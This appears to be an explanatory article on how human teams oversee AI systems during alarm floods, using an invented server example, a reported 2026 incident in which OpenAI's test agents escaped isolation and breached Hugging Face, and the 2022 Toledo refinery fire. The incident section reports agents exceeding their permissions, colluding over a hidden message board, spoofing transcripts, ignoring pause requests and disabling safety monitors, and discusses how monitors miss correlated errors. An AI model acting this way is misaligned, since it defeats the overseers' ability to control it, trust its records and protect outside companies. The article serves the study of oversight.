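# How human teams oversee AI systems when alarms flood in: spoken challenge-and-response protocols

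## Oversight teams, alarm floods and spoken checks: the basics

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system while it works and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to arrange this deliberately by naming the people, training them and giving them a place in its structure. An oversight team is two or more people who jointly monitor an AI system and can question, override or stop it. Crews in refineries, cockpits and warships have done comparable work with older automation for decades.

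In an invented example, Ines, Tom and Farid oversee an AI agent that maintains a company's servers at night. Two other AI systems, called monitors, watch the agent and raise alerts about its work. Shortly after 2 a.m., Monitor A reports that the agent is copying customer records to an address outside the company. Monitor B classifies the same transfer as a routine backup and gives its reasons in several well-written paragraphs. The team receives forty alerts within ten minutes. Ines, who handles the alert queue, thinks she is watching a theft. Tom has read Monitor B's explanation and believes the transfer is a backup. Farid has the authority to stop the agent and is waiting for someone to brief him. Ines and Tom don't know that they disagree.

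### Alerts, alarms and floods

An alert is any notification that something may need attention, whether it comes from a sensor, a rule or an AI system. An alarm is an alert that requires a timely response from a person. If fourteen of the forty alerts require someone to allow or block an action within minutes, and the other twenty-six only record that something happened, the team has forty alerts, of which fourteen are alarms.

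In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance document *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives the usual threshold, using definitions from an American standard and a British industry guide. A flood begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, so an operator who receives fourteen alarms in one ten-minute period and seven in the next is still in a flood.

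The benchmarks count alarms per operator, so whether a team faces a flood depends on how it divides the alarms. By the benchmarks, fourteen alarms are a flood if they all appear on Ines's screen, but not if the three colleagues split them evenly. With an even split, though, each of them sees only a third of what is going on.

Ten alarms in ten minutes is also far above a comfortable workload. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to judge the situation behind an average alarm, correct it and watch the reading return to normal. Its target for a stable plant is therefore about one alarm per ten minutes at each console. It also aims for less than one per cent of time spent in flood. Plants meet these targets largely by reviewing which alarms are needed. All these figures describe process plants with a central control room, and under the guidance, other industries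 should calibrate their own. The flood threshold has not been calibrated for people who review AI outputs, so an AI oversight team can use it only as a rough guide.

### A shared picture of the situation

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In the standard account, published in 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, which are perceiving what is relevant, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the example, perceiving means noticing the transfer and where the data is going. Understanding means knowing whether it is a theft or a backup. Projecting means seeing that, at the present speed, the last record will leave the building in four minutes. Ines and Tom have both reached the first level, but at least one of them has failed at the second.

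In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) found the model in all fourteen systematic reviews they examined. They also report criticisms that situational awareness is only a label for a mixture of mental processes and that three neat levels oversimplify how people make sense of events. The model may well be too tidy as a theory of the mind, but it still gives a team three useful questions to ask one another.

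Moens and colleagues distinguish a team's combined awareness, which is everything its members know between them, from its shared awareness, which is the overlap. Ines, Tom and Farid know a good deal between them, but little of that knowledge overlaps. Three people can also agree on a mistake, so shared situational awareness in the full sense requires a common and correct picture of what is happening, what it means and what comes next.

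Team members find it hard to notice when they understand a situation differently. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, describes people who perceive the same cues, understand different situations and discover the difference only when their actions clash. In the server room, this might happen if Farid stops the agent and Tom, thinking that the backup has crashed, starts it again. The study also notes that people with a shared picture can adjust to each other without speaking, while people without one need a lot of explicit talk, which time pressure may not allow. Talk therefore has to be short to help in an alarm flood, and the team has to know it by heart beforehand.

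Researchers can test for the overlap to some extent. The best-supported method in the survey by Moens and colleagues is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which involves questioning people at intervals during a task and marking their answers right or wrong. Some team versions add up the individual scores. The total measures combined awareness, so it could look good even for a team whose members each know a different third of the situation. To find out whether its overseers share the same understanding, an organisation would have to compare their answers question by question.

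### Spoken checks, and the bias they are meant to counter

Challenge-and-response is a rehearsed exchange in which one person calls out a check and another must answer it from evidence. For example, when Ines asks, "Destination address?", Tom must find the address in the network log and read it out, not just say "It looks fine."

In closed-loop communication, also called three-way communication, the receiver repeats the message and the sender confirms the repetition. For example, Farid says "Stop agent four", Tom says "Stopping agent four", and Farid says "Correct". This catches a misheard number, but it doesn't check whether stopping agent four is the right decision.

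Under the two-challenge rule, a person whose concern gets no adequate answer states it again, then escalates it or acts on it. The rule is meant for situations like Tom dismissing Ines's question.

Automation bias is the habit of relying on automated output without adequate checking, either by following it or by missing what it leaves out. Tom shows the first form when he accepts Monitor B's report about the backup without checking it. The second form would have appeared if both monitors had stayed silent and nobody had looked at the transfer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) explains why good systems make the problem worse. When a system nearly always works, it is rational to pay attention to other things, and a long run without bad consequences leads to what psychologists call learned carelessness. Whether a second person in the room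 reduces the bias should be settled by experiments on pairs rather than by common sense.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can do that. Their answer has four parts:

- causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation and of the available actions;
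- self-control, meaning that the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person actually wants to reduce the risk.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a sufficient degree. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, adopts the four conditions and adds what a workplace has to provide, including enough time and clear roles. The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues grew out of the same seminar and turns the conditions into practical questions.

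Three of these questions concern access to the facts. Is the information available, can the overseer detect it, and does the overseer interpret it correctly? Suppose the network log shows that the destination address belongs to no known backup provider. If Ines has no permission to open the log, the information is unavailable to her. If she can open it but the line is among thousands of others, she will probably not detect it. If Tom finds the line but explains it away because Monitor B was so convincing, he has misinterpreted it. Permissions fix the first problem, a better display fixes the second, and a colleague's challenge mainly helps with the third.

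Power to intervene has to be real. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. Gaube and colleagues add that an intervention must be feasible at that moment, given its effort, its cost and the harm that a wrong intervention could do. Teams can settle part of this in advance:

- Decision rights state beforehand who may pause, stop or restart the system.
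- An escalation trigger is a condition, also set beforehand, that obliges the team to pass a matter upward or stop the system.
- A safe default is the cautious action that takes effect if nobody answers in time.

A safe default can be hard to choose. The Dagstuhl participants discussing remotely supervised cars asked whether a vehicle always has a safe state, and those discussing hiring software found it difficult to define "safe" for a system that does not run in real time.

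Overseers who lose the power to choose may also see their own part in events differently. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These results are self-reported feelings, so they do not show that participants without a choice would have supervised worse. They do suggest that an organisation cannot take away overseers' real options and expect them to keep feeling involved.

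Overseers need both attention and time. Of the four conditions, self-control covers attention, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reads it the same way. Dull work can exhaust attention as well as frantic work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related problem called approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Time is not a separate condition in Sterz and colleagues' scheme, but a shortage of it undermines the others. An overseer with a few seconds to react cannot learn enough, and one with only a split second to override the system has no real power to do so.

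An overseer can also lack fitting intentions for ordinary reasons. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, mention both the planted saboteur and poor working conditions that slowly erode a person's motivation.

The 2024 definition describes a single overseer, but a team can meet every condition without any one member meeting them all. Ines is paying attention, Tom has the log and Farid has the stop button. If nobody speaks, the team is no more effective than its least informed member with authority. The best argument for spoken protocols is that they get the facts to the person who can act on them. Dividing the work also creates a risk. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they noticed that each might leave the responsibility to the other.

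None of this proves that a team that meets the conditions will catch more errors. Sterz and colleagues reached the conditions by argument and say that the effect of many supporting factors still needs empirical research. Four worked cases tested whether people could use the 2026 framework to document oversight, but did not establish whether the oversight improved.

### How AI outputs differ from plant alarms

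Much of what is known about control rooms also applies to overseeing AI systems, because human operators are the same in both settings. One Dagstuhl working group called the human side of the problem "old human factors wine in a new bottle", though the signals from AI systems are less familiar than those in a control room.

A plant alarm usually means that a measurement has passed a set value, and it gives no reasons. An AI monitor can give reasons for its verdict, and they may be persuasive whether or not they are right. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also cite evidence that agents state reasons that do not reflect what drove their actions and write reports that conceal failures. Good reasons can save an overseer a lot of work, but the answer in a challenge-and-response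 exchange must come from evidence. If Ines asks about the transfer, Tom has to answer from the network log rather than read out Monitor B's explanation.

Several AI models may also share the same error, for instance because they learned from similar data or descend from the same base model. Suppose each of two monitors misses one data theft in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss the same theft in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases. If their misses always coincide, the figure is 0.1, and the second monitor adds nothing. More generally, if both have miss rate *p* and their misses have correlation *r*, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.055, more than five times the independent figure. Sensors in a plant can share a fault too, for example when they share a power supply, but engineers can often trace such a link on a drawing. The link between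 two language models is harder to see. An oversight team should therefore treat agreement between monitors as weaker confirmation than it looks. Disagreement feels worse, but it at least shows that one of them is wrong.

An operator can read a plant alarm in seconds and use the rest of the ten minutes to deal with the fault. An AI alert may run to 500 words, so at an ordinary 250 words a minute, the overseer needs two minutes to read it before knowing whether it is an alarm. One person can read five such alerts in ten minutes and do nothing else, so a flood, in the sense of more than a person can manage, starts at half the process-industry threshold. Forty alerts take eighty minutes to read, or nearly half an hour each if three colleagues share them. The alert also only summarises the agent's reasoning traces, plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other components. Mitchell and colleagues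 describe this underlying material as dense, long, fast-moving and scattered across parts that can change or disappear.

The signals can also be hard to spot because, as Gaube and colleagues note, they are often probabilistic, drift over time or become visible only in aggregate, so that no single output looks wrong. Spoken protocols cannot help a team when a system acts faster than anyone can read. For systems in which many agents interact, Gaube and colleagues concede that live human oversight may be infeasible and that developers may have to build in the limits before deployment.

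## OpenAI's incident responders and their alerts in June and July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs in late May, more than six weeks earlier, but the people in charge did not learn what their colleagues knew, even though there was time to tell them.

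On 26 August, OpenAI published a timeline in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The timeline is OpenAI's account of its own mistakes, and it is almost the only source on what the staff knew and decided.

### What the staff saw and what they stopped

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed. The agents had improvised the board by leaving notes for each other on Artifactory, a server OpenAI provided for them to fetch software packages. OpenAI does not say which team saw this, what it concluded, whom it told or whether it stopped anything.

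On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open entry points on the machines in a network. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory the evening before, and OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing this until the next alert.

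That alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had knocked out Artifactory late the previous day. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points they had found. They had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. The shutdown was partial, and most of the repairs were to the server. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

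Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. Meanwhile, at 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took full control of an underlying machine. OpenAI does not say when a person first looked at the alert, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay went into waiting, investigating or deciding.

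OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of the same credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. On 20 July, the two companies compared these details and connected the two cases. OpenAI reports no comparable exchange among its own staff about what they had seen in May, June and early July.

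### How many alerts there were

OpenAI mentions alerts on three dates, but neither of the documents it published on 26 August gives the total number its staff received in these weeks. Without that total, there is no basis for calling the alerts an alarm flood.

The record shows more clearly how little reached the staff. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside research organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board between 8 and 13 July, an average of about ninety every ten minutes. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while it works) for misconduct. According to the company's own summary, *The Hugging Face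 incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors did not run on the evaluations in question.

Even with the monitors switched on, a person or another system would have had to sort the alerts before a reader saw them. If a monitor had raised an alarm for just one message in eight, a single reader would have faced eleven alarms every ten minutes, which is a flood by the process-industry threshold.

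### Why correct findings did not become a shared picture

The team in May saw that agents were communicating and had reached the internet. The responders in June traced the port sweep to its source, and those in July recognised that the agents had taken over a server. By 6 July, OpenAI's staff knew between them that agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, had been online and had taken over a shared machine. In Moens and colleagues' terms, their combined awareness was good but their shared awareness was poor. Ines, Tom and Farid had the same problem, but at OpenAI it extended over six weeks and several departments.

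OpenAI writes that neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response when they dealt with the incident of 5 July. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, on 27 June, so someone only had to tell the leaders about it.

OpenAI does not explain where the information got lost, whom the on-call staff advised, whether they wrote down what they had found about the board, or whether the people on duty on 5 July read it. It also doesn't explain why the staff let the run continue. One plausible reason is that they thought the alert's source excused the activity. A test of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so a responder who learns that a port sweep comes from such a test may consider the matter closed, even though the activity may still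 be unacceptable.

The way OpenAI had divided the work is a better-supported explanation. The company concedes that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising such behaviour can take specialists from several teams. For a security responder on 5 July, the obvious task was to repair a compromised server. Explaining why supposedly isolated agents were cooperating was a job for researchers who study model behaviour. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, which hid the symptom.

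On Endsley's three levels, the responders perceived the activity and understood part of it, but did not foresee what the agents would do after the restart. Before 7 July, a colleague could have asked, "What were the agents using this server for, and what stops them from doing it again?" To answer honestly, someone would have had to look through the old server's storage, which OpenAI had preserved, and the findings of 27 June. This is easy to say in hindsight, and the responders might still have answered that the repairs were sufficient, but they would at least have had to say so to someone who could object.

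### METR's account and the critics

METR and its partner spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, so their account of the agents is at least partly independent of OpenAI's. It can't confirm OpenAI's account of its staff, because OpenAI's investigation process and improvement plans were outside METR's scope, and METR neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

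METR found that agents had learned to make their transcripts show one command while another ran, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained such spoofing in some places, always on a small scale. OpenAI acknowledges attempts to tamper with the record but writes that none of those it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true, since an unaltered log can still contain a misleading entry. In that case, a member of an oversight team who answered a colleague's challenge by reading out such an entry would be wrong despite relying on evidence from the log.

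Journalists judged OpenAI's timeline more harshly than OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes more bluntly that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. This merges two events, because in OpenAI's timeline the advice not to stop a run came a month after the May observation. OpenAI itself wrote in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in its summary of the same day that they "should" have.

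Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face incident demands urgent congressional oversight* calls the incident a foreseeable governance failure and demands an account of the period between Hugging Face repelling the intruder and OpenAI noticing anything. OpenAI's table of key events has no entries between the morning of 13 July and the alert of 19 July.

Other criticism concerns warnings from people. A New York Times article, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees say that no additional security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman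 responded that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. If the employees are right, this failure did not happen because staff stayed silent. The two-challenge rule would have done little to help them, because they had already taken their concerns to executives.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would need, among other things, to be able to interview staff. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, went further and asked for the access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. Interviews are probably the only way to find out what the on-call staff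 were thinking on 27 June.

### Triggers, decision rights and a default that stops the run

OpenAI's plan of August 2026 addresses most of these failures. Its escalation triggers are to be graded by severity, with a set response at each level. OpenAI gives three examples:

- an attempt to get around a boundary;
- unauthorised coordination between agents;
- circumvention of another company's security controls.

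With a trigger for unauthorised coordination, the team in May would only have needed to recognise a message board, not understand what it meant. The on-call staff in June would have had to report the board even if they thought the run could continue. A trigger is useful because the person who first sees a sign is often badly placed to judge its significance.

The company also promises to specify which teams must help respond to misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. It wants to settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. That last power would have mattered on 7 July. OpenAI does not say who allowed the evaluations to resume or what that person knew about the message board.

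The agents' own use of command words illustrates why decision rights matter. METR reports that they developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to coordinate their work. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it doubted that an attack on Hugging Face was within its task. Another agent then posted GO on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and carried on. In other cases, agents ignored requests to pause. A human crew could also fail in these ways if its members learn the command words without settling who may use them and on what grounds.

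Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the run continued because staff did not think it necessary to stop.

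If the rule had been applied to the alert of 19 July, with both half-hours used in full, it would have led to a pause at about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. But the rule might not have covered this alert, because OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool. The planned escalation triggers are supposed to cover security signals too.

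The term "false positive" also leaves a loophole. The alert of 27 June correctly detected a port sweep, and the responders found its source. Someone under pressure could treat an alert as false because its cause is known, and let the run continue. The rule would be safer if responders had to show evidence that OpenAI had permitted the activity.

In August, OpenAI was working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation automatically if the paged staff did not respond within "a short period of time", which it did not specify. The eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. A safe default is easier to choose for an evaluation than for the remotely supervised cars that the Dagstuhl participants discussed, because stopping a test wastes computing time and delays research but doesn't leave a vehicle standing in traffic. A company that copied the rule for an AI system that runs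 live services would first have to check how a shutdown would affect the people who depend on those services.

### What had changed by late 2026

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In October, it described a test in which it replayed the recorded incident with its newer monitors running. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

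This counterfactual is OpenAI's own, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that no independent validation of it has appeared. OpenAI also applied what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitors it used to review past training runs. If the newer monitors benefited from the same work, it is less surprising that they recognise the incident.

It is also unclear which escape OpenAI counted from to get "more than 30 hours". In its timeline, agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. OpenAI therefore seems to have counted from a later escape, perhaps the one on the night of 9 July. If so, the replay does not show how the monitors would have handled the earlier one.

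Paging someone does not stop a run. On 27 June, an alert reached responders and they found the message board, but the evaluation continued. The replay measures how much sooner people would have known. Their response would have depended on the triggers and decision rights.

A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The alert quickly led OpenAI to pause the training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. The 18 minutes before the review began are not directly comparable with the five and a half hours of 19 July, which ended with the start of a shutdown. OpenAI's staff were also watching for this kind of escape by then, so the case is weak evidence of how they would handle an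 unfamiliar one.

By the end of October, the monitoring covered every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the company sorts the alerts. A screening layer that uses little compute looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI accepts some false alarms from this layer so that it misses less. Because it can still miss things, OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity it doesn't flag to the next layer, where an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. The most sensitive work, including the training of frontier models, goes straight to this reviewer. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened.

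This sorting should protect people from a flood of alerts, and some sorting is unavoidable with limited reviewers. But it also means that AI systems determine much of what the staff see. If the reviewer and the investigator are related models, they may miss the same problems. Monitoring can also fail before any alerts are sorted. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in early October agents switched off or removed monitoring during two internal coding jobs.

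There is less evidence about the organisational changes than about the monitors. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. OpenAI described the escalation triggers, response owners and decision rights mostly as plans, and METR did not review them. In August, OpenAI was still developing the feature that automatically ends an evaluation when an alert goes unanswered.

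Any such process depends on staff who are willing to use it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes a dispute over three employees whom OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October. Two had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and one of them was METR's technical contact. In an open letter, the three wrote that communications about the dismissals were making current employees "afraid to speak" up. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The dispute came too late to explain events in June or July, but an on-call engineer who believes the letter may hesitate to challenge a colleague who says the run can continue.

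## The Toledo refinery fire of 2022: 3,712 alarms in twelve hours

On the evening of 20 September 2022, a cloud of flammable vapour caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The control system logged every alarm, so a full count exists, unlike for OpenAI. There are also recordings of what people said to one another over the radio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs the day from these records and from interviews. The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose fines.

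### Who was on duty

One console in the control room covered six parts of the refinery, including the tower that separates crude oil into its components. Normally one board operator ran the console, but two were on the night shift of 20 September. One had qualified recently and had worked alone in the control room for less than a month. The other had six years' experience and had come in after a call asking for help. A refinery coordinator was in charge of the control room.

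Board operators watch readings and move many valves from their screens, but they depend on outside operators for manual work. Three outside operators covered the area that night. A trainee who had joined the refinery in March stayed after the day shift to help them, and one of the three was his brother. The control room and the outside crew talked by radio.

### A day of upsets

The trouble began the night before the fire, when water got into the naphtha, a light and highly flammable liquid that the refinery separates from crude oil. This raised the pressure in a unit downstream. Just after 7 a.m., a relief valve there began opening and slamming shut so violently that the pipes shook.

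An outside operator gave four warnings over the radio within two minutes, saying "somebody needs to make a call" and asking for approval to close off the valve. At 7:48, outside operators asked to route the flow around the affected section. The day-shift coordinator agreed at 7:55, but a leak that had started a minute earlier blocked the way to the valve they needed. At 8:12, a drain pipe broke off.

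The operator had spoken up more times than the two-challenge rule requires, but nobody took the next step, which is to act. Some of the refinery's procedures gave every qualified operator full authority to shut down a unit in unsafe conditions, yet the person standing next to the shaking pipe asked for permission.

The leaking naphtha did not ignite. The refinery shut down the damaged unit and bypassed the gas plant, which normally also takes naphtha. The crude tower kept running, but its naphtha could now go only to storage, through a valve too small for surges. During the day shift, the tower's pressure rose high enough to open relief valves 11 times, and its high-pressure alarm stayed active for about eight hours.

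Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or circulating the oil inside it without new feed. They decided to keep it running and agreed on steps to stabilize it, such as lowering the furnace temperature. One of them drafted an email summary but never sent it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone told the night shift, whose coordinator later said he had "no technical guidance" for running the tower in this condition.

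After the fire, the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure that states when operators must shut the tower down or put it into circulation. According to the Board, this escalation trigger would have required operators to do one or the other before noon.

### The last hour

Just before 5 p.m., a board operator on the night shift cut off the supply of light crude oil to reduce the amount of naphtha. The abrupt change upset the tower again. At about 5:40, the level in the drum that collects the tower's naphtha jumped from 65 to 89 per cent in less than two minutes. An overflow could have shut down another unit, so the board operators decided to send the naphtha to the idle gas plant.

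They did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower. The plant's gas inlet was also still open, so the plant was less isolated than the word "bypassed" suggested. Once naphtha reached the height of that inlet, it could run through the bypass into the fuel gas mix drum, which blends gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers and normally holds hardly any liquid.

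| Time (p.m.) | In the control room | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| 5:41 | An operator opens the naphtha valve to the gas plant | |
| 5:53 | Two high-level alarms sound for the gas plant's tower | |
| 6:06 | An operator temporarily hides both alarms | |
| 6:09 | | Naphtha starts running into the mix drum |
| 6:10 | High-level alarms sound for the drum | |
| 6:16 | An operator radios the outside crew to check the drum | |
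| 6:17 | | The crew starts draining it to the flare system and the sewer |
| 6:20 | | A furnace begins to emit black smoke |
| 6:21 | An operator tells the crew to drain the drum as fast as possible | The crew confirms that the level is above the sight glass |
| 6:27 | The coordinator calls for a shutdown of the refinery | |
| 6:30 | No gas alarm sounds | A gas detector near the drum sounds its horn |
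| 6:32 | One of the drum's gauges falls to zero | The brothers open small valves, releasing naphtha to the ground |
| 6:35 | An operator says the level may have dropped | |
| 6:36 | | An outside operator reports that it is still high |
| 6:38 | | The brothers open a larger maintenance valve |
| 6:46 | | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 | An operator closes the naphtha valve to the gas plant | |

### What the radio exchange settled

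The exchange at 6:21 was sound closed-loop communication. An outside operator had reported "I'm not even in the sight glass", the tube that shows the liquid level. This could have meant that the drum was almost empty or that the liquid had risen past the top of the tube. The board operator asked whether the level was above the glass, and the outside operator confirmed that it was, which resolved the ambiguity. The board operator then told the crew to "just drain it as fast as you guys can", and the answer was "We are."

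Everyone on the radio now knew the drum was too full, but nobody had established what the liquid was, where it was coming from or where it could safely go. The board operators knew they had sent naphtha to the gas plant forty minutes earlier, but had not realised it was overflowing into the drum. The outside crew did not know about the transfer.

The liquid in this drum had usually been a solution of amines in water, which does not burn. The night shift supervisor and others assumed that they were draining the same solution again, and the Board thinks the brothers may have assumed so too. The supervisor told an outside operator to keep breathing apparatus close by because the solution can contain poisonous hydrogen sulphide, but this did not reduce the danger of fire.

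The order to drain the drum also assumed that draining could empty it. Naphtha was flowing into the gas plant at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the highest rate the meter could show. The enclosed line from the drum to the flare system could remove about 9,800. Fully opening the sewer drain as well would have raised the total to about 25,400, but the new owner later estimated that the naphtha valve could supply 30,000. The remedy was to close that valve, which the board operators could do from their console, but the outside crew did not know it was open and so could not ask them to close it.

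A listener can repeat an instruction correctly and still make different assumptions from the speaker about what it means. At Toledo, "drain it" had a different meaning for a water-based solution than it would have had for naphtha. The refinery's general procedure for draining equipment required people to identify the material and agree on a destination, and it prohibited draining anything to the ground. The crew did not follow it in the emergency, and no specific procedure covered a high level in this drum. A short challenge such as "What is the liquid, and how do we know?" could have covered the same points.

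### Two gauges and a false reading

The drum's two level gauges gave the control room the evidence to answer that question. One used radar to measure the height of any liquid. The other measured pressure, which depends on the liquid's weight, and converted it into a height by assuming the liquid was about as dense as water. For a liquid of relative density *d*, the pressure gauge therefore showed the true level multiplied by *d*/0.998. Naphtha has a relative density of about 0.67, so if it covered the whole measured range, the radar gauge would show 100 per cent and the pressure gauge about 67 per cent.

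These were the readings at Toledo. A drum full of amine solution would have put both gauges near 100 per cent, so the readings that looked like an instrument fault were a sign that the drum contained a hydrocarbon.

Naphtha had also overflowed along this route in 2019, when the gauges likewise disagreed, showing 100 and about 65 per cent. That time, operators closed the naphtha valve before any liquid reached the furnaces. Internal investigators proposed no long-term measures against the overflow, and the refinery did not effectively tell its board operators about the event. The refinery had no alarm for a gauge difference of more than 10 per cent until the new owner installed one after the fire.

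At 6:32, the brothers opened a small bleed valve at the pressure gauge, which upset the pressure difference the gauge relied on. The reading immediately fell to zero, although the drum was still full. Three minutes later, a board operator said over the radio that the level "might have broke", meaning it might have begun to fall. Someone asked for the drum's status, and an outside operator reported a high level in the sight glass.

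This was a check answered from evidence, and it corrected the mistake within about a minute. Nobody seems to have then asked why the gauge had dropped to zero. It had dropped because someone had opened a valve and naphtha was running onto the ground. The Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room knew this in the ten minutes that remained.

### How large the flood was

The console received 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., which includes the first three minutes of the fire. Alarms arrived at an average rate of about 52 every ten minutes, or one every 12 seconds. Only two ten-minute periods between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. had fewer than ten alarms. On the night shift, the rate before the fire ranged from 24 to 281 every ten minutes.

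All these figures are for one console. Even if the two board operators on the night shift had shared the alarms equally, each would have received up to 140 in ten minutes.

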